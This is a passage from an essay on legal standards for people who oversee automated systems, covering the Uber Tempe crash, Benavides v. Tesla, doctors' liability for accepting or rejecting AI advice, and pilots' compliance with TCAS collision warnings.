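The remedy is weaker if people can argue about whether the triggering fact was visible. The rule "brake when a pedestrian enters the road" makes clear what Vasquez had to do, but people would still dispute when she could have seen Herzberg. Early opinions on this varied widely. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that the crash would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode". Herzberg appears on the car's cameras about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague, who stood in dark clothes with a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The police eventually called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

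The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. Knowing this kind of thing affects what people think others can see. Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004) showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly came into focus. People who already knew whose face it was overestimated how early someone else would recognise it.

At the car's actual speed, 637 feet would have given Vasquez almost ten seconds. The NTSB's more careful estimate was two to four seconds, because it allowed for the curve before the crash site, where even attentive drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. If Vasquez had looked up only at the last second, she would have broken the rule on either figure. But the choice of figure could decide the case of a driver who had been watching the road and braked a second too late.

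An alarm avoids most of this trouble because the system logs when it sounds. A court might still have to decide whether the driver could hear it, but that is easier to test than whether she could pick out a dark coat at night. A drafter who wants to limit the effect of hindsight should prefer a trigger that a machine records to one that a person has to perceive.

Rules fixed beforehand also affect who is easy to blame. Uber banned Vasquez from using her phone and required her to hold a set posture, and footage showed how well she complied. Uber itself faced almost no comparable rules. Federal guidance on automated cars was voluntary, and Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing with a driver on board. Under the rules in force in March 2018, Vasquez had broken a clear one, while Uber had broken few or none by disabling Volvo's automatic braking and removing the second employee.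 Polk gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether this influenced her decision. But a court that relied only on existing rules would tend to be harder on overseers than on the companies that write their instructions.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and its makers. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

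In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin applies the idea to Tempe, calling Vasquez a "liability sponge" and treating her distraction as a normal result of watching a machine that rarely fails. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, makes a related complaint about the accident investigators. They concluded that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and Vasquez had completed the route more than 70 times. Yet they named her failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision only as contributing factors.

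The description fits Vasquez only in part. She could have taken control by touching the wheel or the brake, and Uber's training programme had included practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. Boredom explains a wandering gaze better than it explains a television programme that was already playing before the car reached a public road. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers said, Uber bears more of the responsibility. Elish's idea applies better to the distribution of blame, because Uber made several of the decisions that left Herzberg's life dependent on one person's attention but faced no criminal charge.

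Ordinary people may distribute blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had one driver in charge and another who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both erred, participants blamed the machine less.

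In Tempe, the software misread the scene and Vasquez didn't correct it. Awad and colleagues worried that when both the machine and the driver make errors, juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers, and they suggested that national regulation might be needed. But their participants read short invented stories, whereas a trial gives the injured side weeks to explain what the company did wrong.

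### Dividing fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami considered a similar combination of errors in 2025. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was responsible.

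In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, in line with the experiments by Awad and colleagues, but it still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Part of the case against Tesla did not depend on hindsight. In 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB had responded to an earlier Autopilot death by asking six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways of detecting that a driver had stopped paying attention.

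Civil courts can divide fault in this way, but a criminal court cannot find someone 67% guilty of a homicide. It can convict several people, but only if a prosecutor charges them. No civil jury divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death.

### Proposals to tie fault to control

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spanish and French law and proposes that liability depend on whether the overseer could really have controlled the system. Her abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), lists four conditions for effective control: the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real possibility of contradicting it, and the power to intervene. Even if these are present and the overseer performs badly, a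 court must still find that this failure caused the harm. If they are absent, the court has to identify who controlled the conditions that mattered, and liability does not pass automatically to the company that deployed or built the system.

This test would not clearly excuse Vasquez. She had the power to intervene, and nothing prevented her from using it. Her information was incomplete because the screen didn't show that the software kept relabelling Herzberg, but she could have seen Herzberg herself. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so causation is not a large obstacle. Her best argument would be that nobody can keep watch alone for hours over a car that seldom makes mistakes. The four conditions don't address this directly, though a court could treat it as part of whether her power to intervene was real. The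 test would at least require the court to examine Uber's decisions about the brakes and the second employee.

Htin concentrates on the companies. He starts from the American negligence formula, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. With AI, he argues, courts struggle to say what precaution an overseer should have taken, so they are tempted to infer from the accident that she didn't take it. He would replace this open standard with duties that a court can check. A company that deploys an AI system would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do and train her on the system's failures. A developer whose system causes unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the system in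 use and report its failures.

These duties would have helped against Uber, which had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash. But recognised standards can be undemanding, and a company could follow one on paper while its supervisors didn't watch the driver footage.

Htin's safe harbour also protects companies rather than overseers. Silva Urdaneta's test protects overseers, but a court would apply it after the accident, when it is easy to assume that anyone paying attention could have taken control. A legislature could create a safe harbour for safety drivers that protects them from liability for a missed takeover if the car's records show that their eyes were on the road and their hands were in position. Vasquez would not have qualified. A driver who met those conditions but still failed to make out Herzberg in time would have been safe from prosecution, and she would have known the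 conditions before the trip began.

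## Doctors who accept or reject advice from AI

Unlike a safety driver, who can fail by doing nothing, a doctor who consults an AI must make a decision. In Baum and Laux's terms she is a gate, because the patient gets no treatment until she chooses one. The AI might recommend a drug or flag a scan as abnormal, and she either accepts the advice or overrides it. If the patient is harmed and sues, the court will judge the doctor by the medical standard of care, an open standard that courts base mostly on what other doctors do.

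### Custom and reasonable care

New Jersey judges, for example, tell jurors to judge a doctor against the "knowledge and skill normally possessed and used by the average physician", according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025). Jurors are not allowed to guess what that involves and must usually learn it from expert witnesses. The details of the standard therefore come from professional custom, and Korobkin thought standards of this kind were easier to predict.

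Courts occasionally find doctors negligent even when they followed customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had gone blind from glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, whose risk was one in 25,000, but Washington State's Supreme Court still found her doctor negligent. Most commentators regard the case as an anomaly. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American courts often cite, moved some way towards the court's position. Its new text requires care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". Juries may sometimes find that a customary practice falls short of this standard, though according to the abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

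Neither version tells a doctor when she must reject an AI's advice. Doctors have not used most medical AI long enough to develop a settled custom. In the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote that they knew of no case that directly addressed how AI changes the standard. They thought courts were unlikely to want doctors to defer blindly to AI, since it might recommend a huge dose of thalidomide for a pregnant patient's mild nausea. They left open how far a doctor must question less absurd advice, especially when nobody can inspect the AI's reasoning.

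### Eight possible outcomes

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines what ordinary malpractice law implies for doctors when an AI recommends either the standard treatment or an unusual one.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment given | Patient | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | Recovers | No |
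| Standard | Accepts | Standard | Harmed | Probably not |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | Recovers | No |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | Harmed | Probably |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | Recovers | No |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | Harmed | Probably |
| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | Recovers | No |
| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | Harmed | Probably not |

The AI's advice makes no difference to the last column. A doctor is likely to be liable only if she gives an unusual treatment and it harms the patient. For choices between treatments, the open standard therefore works much like a bright-line trigger for overriding the AI whenever it recommends an unusual treatment. Doctors can predict the result, but the trigger is over-inclusive. In the last row, the AI had found a better treatment, and the patient suffered because the doctor kept to the usual one. If she did so to avoid a lawsuit,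 she made a defensive override.

Price and colleagues concluded that the safest course was to use AI only to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway. Gerke gave the same advice to Medical Economics (2025) six years later. Price and colleagues also recognized the drawback that doctors will ignore an AI where it improves on current practice.

They expect the sixth row to change first. Malpractice law generally protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, so once enough doctors accept a particular AI's unusual advice, others can safely do the same. The last row should change more slowly, because the same doctrine protects doctors who stick to older methods.

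The table is much less useful for diagnosis, because a radiologist looking for a bleed in the brain has no standard answer to follow. Any competent radiologist would report a bleed she saw, so the dispute is about whether she should have seen it.

### How mock jurors judged the treatment cases

Jurors might not share the lawyers' view of the table. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed responses from 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension questions. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician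 could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher average rating means that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

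| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, which is consistent with the law, but their ratings for unusual advice departed from it. A doctor who rejected the fivefold dose and gave the normal one should be legally safe, but the Americans in 2020 rated her slightly below a doctor who gave the fivefold dose because an AI recommended it. In the three later samples, the ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice were statistically equivalent. A doctor who overrides an AI defensively may therefore get less protection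 from a jury than she expects.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points among Americans in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Opinion may have shifted, but the question's wording also changed. Tacconelli and colleagues think German physicians judge as American laypeople do, giving weight both to the AI's advice and to standard practice. The evidence is weaker for the physicians than for the lay samples, because the statistical interaction that indicates this pattern was not significant among them.

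Both experiments used one cancer case and asked for ratings instead of verdicts. Participants heard no expert witnesses, who would have testified at length about a fivefold dose.

### When a radiologist misses what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They asked more than 1,300 people for verdicts in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

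In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

Some of that increase is reasonable, because an AI's flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 97% of those and 11% of the normal ones. It will flag about 49 scans with a bleed and 105 without. About two in three flags are then false, but the jury sees only a case in which the flag was correct. Hindsight makes this worse in radiology than in most fields. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who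 missed it.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein thinks people otherwise imagine that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that knowing the error rates also makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. A defendant can cite error rates only if someone has measured them, so a hospital that never checks its AI deprives its doctors of this defence.

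The same group published a follow-up in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The AI had flagged the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed and missed it. She read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing the flag. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when she read it twice.

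Fewer people blamed the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though she missed the bleed both times. The share who blamed her was also close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which suggests that recording an independent opinion first removes most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. These figures don't show whether it also helps patients.

### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

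Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which they asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced physicians. The paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November.

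The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and zero in the last ten. In the last ten they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to classify each sound before seeing it, and could then change their minds.

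The participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. Accepting every AI answer in the first block would have given 90%, so they must have rejected some correct advice. In the last block, they accepted wrong advice from the AI in about 42% of cases, which accounted for all their wrong answers. Those who first classified the sounds on their own did not get worse at it as the AI became less accurate, but they became less confident and often gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed.

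Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who had done so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The procedure that made mock jurors more forgiving therefore did not make these doctors more accurate. The two studies concern different tasks, and the radiologist's AI was right while the heart-sound AI was wrong, so double reading may still catch bleeds. But a court that accepted double reading as a safe harbour would be relying on the jurors' intuition about what careful doctors do, without evidence that the procedure protects patients.

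Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

The laboratory task was harder than clinical work in some ways, because participants could not examine the patient. But the failure was far more abrupt than most real ones, which should have made it easier to notice. Other experiments had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI. When its suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%. Doctors can also be too slow to accept correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists kept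 making most of their mistakes on one difficult type of case even after an AI prompted them with the right diagnosis.

### What "if necessary" can require of someone who hasn't noticed

Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to override the heart-sound AI "if necessary". That phrase covers both the decision to reject the AI's answer for the current patient and the decision to stop using the AI because it no longer works.

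In the first decision, the hospital can fairly expect a doctor to listen properly and take her own finding seriously. The participants could classify heart sounds fairly well on their own, so this is within her ability, but it would be unfair to demand that she always be right.

The second decision is different because if 30 of 48 trained people fail to report a malfunction even when asked about it, a defendant's expert could testify that competent doctors commonly miss it. She would probably escape liability under a standard based on custom, and a jury applying the newer standard could find her liable only by expecting more than most of her peers could manage. Neither verdict would help the next patient, and, as at the water plant, a harsher penalty would not help anyone notice the failure.

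The hospital can check the AI's accuracy more easily than the doctor can. An AI that is 96% accurate would make four or more errors in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of ten cases, so a hospital that later learned the correct diagnoses could have suspended this one after the second block. The doctor can't do that calculation while she is still waiting for the results. Even doctors who see results may not use them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians kept favouring patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as responsive to a treatment, although the recoveries they saw did not differ between the groups.

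Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share accountability, because they can monitor many cases at once. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought patients might sue a hospital directly over how it selected or supervised an AI, but in 2024 they had seen no reported decisions on such claims.

### Recording a reason for disagreement

Requiring a doctor to write down her reason whenever she disagrees with the AI is one way to make her duty more definite. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, recommends something close to this. It says that doctors who depart from an AI's advice should "document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. Doctors who follow the advice should also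 have a rationale and record how they used the AI, but the guidance asks for a written justification most explicitly when they disagree.

Writing the notes adds a modest amount of work. In the brain-bleed example, a radiologist who correctly rejected all 105 false flags and spent a minute on each note would need an hour and three quarters per 1,000 scans. But doctors have to write a paragraph only when they reject the AI's answer, and can accept it with one click, so the rule pushes those who are tired at the end of a long shift towards automation bias.

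It would also do little to stop defensive overrides of unusual treatments. The FSMB guidance says that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that the AI's advice would fall below the standard of care. A doctor who rejects a promising but unusual drug can give that reason in a few words, even if she is mainly worried about a lawsuit. A doctor who overrides the AI because she hears no murmur has much less to write, although her override may be more valuable.

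When a doctor rejects an AI's warning, a note made at the time is good protection against hindsight in court, because it shows what she saw and thought before anyone knew the outcome. It also proves that she knew of the warning and dismissed it. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting AI advice might affect liability. But *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images. At those institutions, the patient's lawyer will have the warning even if the doctor wrote nothing, so she is better off with a specific reason on file. A stock phrase such as "clinical judgement" would show that she saw the warning without explaining why she rejected it. Public agencies that require officials to justify departing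 from a risk score face a similar problem.

### A second reading when doctor and AI disagree

The other proposal is to have a second doctor review the case whenever the first one disagrees with the AI. This is a bright-line trigger, and a computer can record when it occurs. The proposal requires another opinion before a decision is made, but it doesn't require anyone to override the AI.

A colleague's reading takes longer than a note, and the 105 false flags alone would add over a tenth to the number of readings. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that even having the same radiologist read twice increases reading time. A stroke patient can't wait an hour for a colleague, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, preferably one with a time limit that anyone can check.

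In diagnosis, a second reading should reduce the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues, told Penn State that radiologists avoid disagreeing with the AI because a mistake "will be used against you", and that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients. A radiologist who can pass the disagreement to a colleague has less reason to order a test she thinks is pointless. Some of the interviewed physicians already consulted other specialists before prescribing, partly for legal protection. The rule would help less with unusual treatments, because the second doctor faces the same malpractice law and so has the same reason to prefer the standard treatment.

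The wording has to specify whether disagreement is judged by the doctor's first answer or her final one. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was wrong every time, and participants ended up agreeing with it in about 42% of cases. A trigger based on final answers would send none of those cases to a second doctor, so it would miss the cases where automation bias had done the most damage. The hospital should therefore have the doctor record her answer before she sees the AI's, and compare the two. The second doctor should also answer before seeing either.

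Those first answers would also help the hospital detect when the AI is failing. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI in 26% of cases if it was 90% accurate, 44% if it was 60% accurate and 80% if it was always wrong. The hospital could set an alarm to go off when the disagreement rate rises, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses or relying on any one doctor to notice the change.

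A second reading is stronger evidence than a note. The standard of care depends on what competent colleagues would do, and the second reader is a competent colleague who gave an opinion before anyone knew the outcome. If she agreed with the first doctor, the patient's lawyer would have a hard time arguing that the decision was incompetent. If she agreed with the AI and the first doctor went ahead anyway, he would very likely lose the case.

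Under the American Law Institute's new text, the second-reading rule could become a partial safe harbour if a professional body adopted it. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, a doctor may cite her compliance with an authoritative practice guideline in her defence, though the jury need not accept it. A patient can't use the guideline to prove that the doctor breached her duty. A radiologist would therefore gain some protection by following the rule, and skipping it because a patient was dying would not by itself make her negligent.

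## Pilots, collision warnings and the go-around rule

A doctor who disagrees with an AI can ask a colleague to look at the scan, but a pilot who doubts a collision warning has only seconds to decide. The warning system in airliners follows fixed logic and doesn't learn from data, but it is still useful for thinking about AI oversight because aviation has decades of records on how trained people behave under written rules about when to act.

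Two rules have particularly good records, although pilots often fail to comply with them. One requires pilots to follow the collision warning system's commands to climb or descend. The other requires them to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not under steady control by a set height.

### How the system gives its commands

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out whether any of them is on a collision course. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes the version in use in 2002. If another aircraft gets too close, a voice first calls "traffic, traffic". The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb, climb", and an instrument shows how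 fast to climb.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. The pilots must switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre themselves within five seconds, whereas UN rules give the driver of an automated car at least ten seconds' warning.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that did not display conflict warnings, and they had switched off the main telephone system. A controller in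 Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach the Swiss controller by telephone.

| Seconds before impact | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly | | |
| 36 | | Starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | | Starts to descend |
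| 33 | | Copilot points out the command to climb; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction to descend | | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot mentions it again | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died. TCAS can reverse its commands if one crew goes the wrong way, but only when the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same height, so they never met that condition.

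The Tupolev's captain had two contradictory instructions and no clear guidance on which to follow. Procedures for using TCAS published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that nothing should prevent pilots from exercising their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and, in BFU's translation, said crews should follow TCAS commands "if it is necessary". Another paragraph of the manual prohibited manoeuvring against a command, a rule the captain broke. The crew therefore had both an open standard and a bright-line rule for the same emergency.

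There was a clearer instruction in training objectives from 1997, under which pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. ICAO (2002) reproduced these objectives in a letter to governments after the collision. But the instruction was in an attachment about training, and the main procedures did not deal with such a conflict. BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident. It also thought the captain's decision was understandable from his point of view, and that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

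### A duty not to override

Two large airliners had already nearly collided over Japan in January 2001, after a crew manoeuvred against TCAS in the same kind of conflict. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency tightened its procedures after the two accidents. The revised *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take precedence. Pilots must also never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

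This bright-line trigger requires the pilot to override the autopilot and depart from the controller's instruction, but in most cases it forbids her to override TCAS. She may not do so merely because she thinks she has a better idea.

The safety exception is an open standard, but its drafting limits the damage it can do. As written, it applies to the duty to follow a TCAS command but not to the ban on doing the opposite. FlightGlobal reports advice that a pilot commanded to climb when her aircraft is already near its maximum altitude should climb at least a little and never descend. The exception therefore mostly lets her do less than TCAS commands, rather than the opposite.

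Regulators have also removed an older exception. A 2001 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which BFU quotes, let crews disregard a command if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. But a pilot can see one aircraft while TCAS is reacting to another, especially at night. The FAA's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* now tells pilots to follow the command even when what they see contradicts it, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, gives the same advice.

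ICAO kept the clause about best judgement in the revised text, alongside the new duties. A pilot who disobeyed could still cite it, though she would have to explain why the specific duties didn't settle the matter. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, sets out the same duties without the clause. Under this rule, once a pilot reports a command, the controller may not redirect the aircraft and is not responsible for keeping it apart from others until it returns to his instructions. This depends on the controller hearing the pilot's radio report. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the command, but the controller never heard them. BFU recommended that aircraft send the information to controllers automatically.

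### Why two aircraft need a predictable rule

The Tupolev captain's decision to descend was not a bad one in itself. His aircraft had lost about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Descending was fatal because the Boeing's crew was also descending, following a command he could not hear.

When a pilot goes against TCAS, the result depends on what the other aircraft's crew does in the same few seconds, whereas the result of the water operator stopping the dosing against her instructions depends on the state of the water. Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of what TCAS commands in one encounter in ten. The two aircraft will then move in the same direction in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In another 1%, both crews do the opposite and avoid each other by luck.

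Better judgement doesn't solve this problem. One pilot may have an excellent reason to descend, such as a clear view of the traffic above, but the other crew doesn't know her reason and has no time to discuss it. Her decision is safe only if the other crew can predict it, and they can predict it only if she does what the system commands. Predictability usually matters because it is fair to the overseer, but here it also prevents the collision.

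Pilots need a common rule in order to coordinate, and "always obey the controller" would be just as clear as a rule that favours TCAS. Favouring TCAS is better because TCAS issues a command only when the normal methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and the controller may be the one who failed. The controller's radar also updates more slowly, and he may not know that TCAS has issued a command.

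The argument depends on a situation that is less common than the Überlingen case suggests. Michalski and Drozdowski, two analysts at the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, studied 1,084 encounters that led to a TCAS command, and in only 172 of them did both aircraft receive a command. In the other 84%, there was no second command to coordinate with. However, a pilot can't tell which kind of encounter she is in, so she would have to obey every command to be safe when both aircraft receive one. An overseer who works alone, as the water operator does, has no comparable reason to give up her own judgement.

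### What the radar shows about compliance

Pilots often fail to follow collision warnings correctly, even though the rule is clear, a voice tells them when it applies, and their own lives are at stake. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier Eurocontrol study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The figure rose to 36% for follow-up alarms.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. They first applied the industry's guidance strictly and checked each aircraft eight seconds after the command. Only 38% were doing what TCAS had commanded, and 34% appeared to be doing the opposite. But this method can misclassify a pilot who was climbing fast when told to level off, because she may be slowing her climb correctly and still be going up. Their second method allowed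 five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration. On this measure, 55% complied and about 1% went the wrong way. The table shows the second method's results by type of command.

| Command | Cases | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | Under 1% | 5% |

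Pilots seldom repeat the Überlingen error of going the wrong way. They did so in nine of the 270 cases with a command to climb or descend. Much more often, they moved in the right direction too slowly or did not respond.

Even a weak response matters. Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at the closest encounters, in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the seven cases where pilots followed a command to climb or descend, the aircraft passed about 460 feet apart vertically on average, compared with about 280 feet in the 26 cases where pilots did not respond. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

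The radar data can't show why pilots did not comply, and the study did not investigate their reasons. They may consider many commands unnecessary. TCAS typically issues a level-off command when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that height, even though the pilot already intends to level off. The researchers mention a common view that pilots delay their response until they reach the assigned height, as one would expect if they thought the trigger was over-inclusive.

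But pilots complied about twice as often with commands to level off as with commands to climb or descend, the opposite of what we would expect if needless commands were the main cause of poor compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, so the problem isn't limited to low altitude, where people in aviation often assume that pilots ignore commands because they can see the other aircraft.

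Lack of practice probably explains some of the weak responses. Pilots rarely have to climb or descend at the required rate, which is a bigger manoeuvre than levelling off. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a pilot survey, reports that training covers some of the more demanding commands only about 30% of the time. About 5% of the pilots who had not followed a command had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Punishing a pilot who climbs too slowly would do little to improve her flying, because she is already trying to obey.

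Airbus has developed two functions that change the warning system rather than the rule. One reduces the number of commands in congested airspace, so crews receive fewer unnecessary ones. The other helps crews carry out commands by using the autopilot or the guidance display. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, explains how airlines can use recorded flight data to check crews' responses.

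### The rule for abandoning a landing

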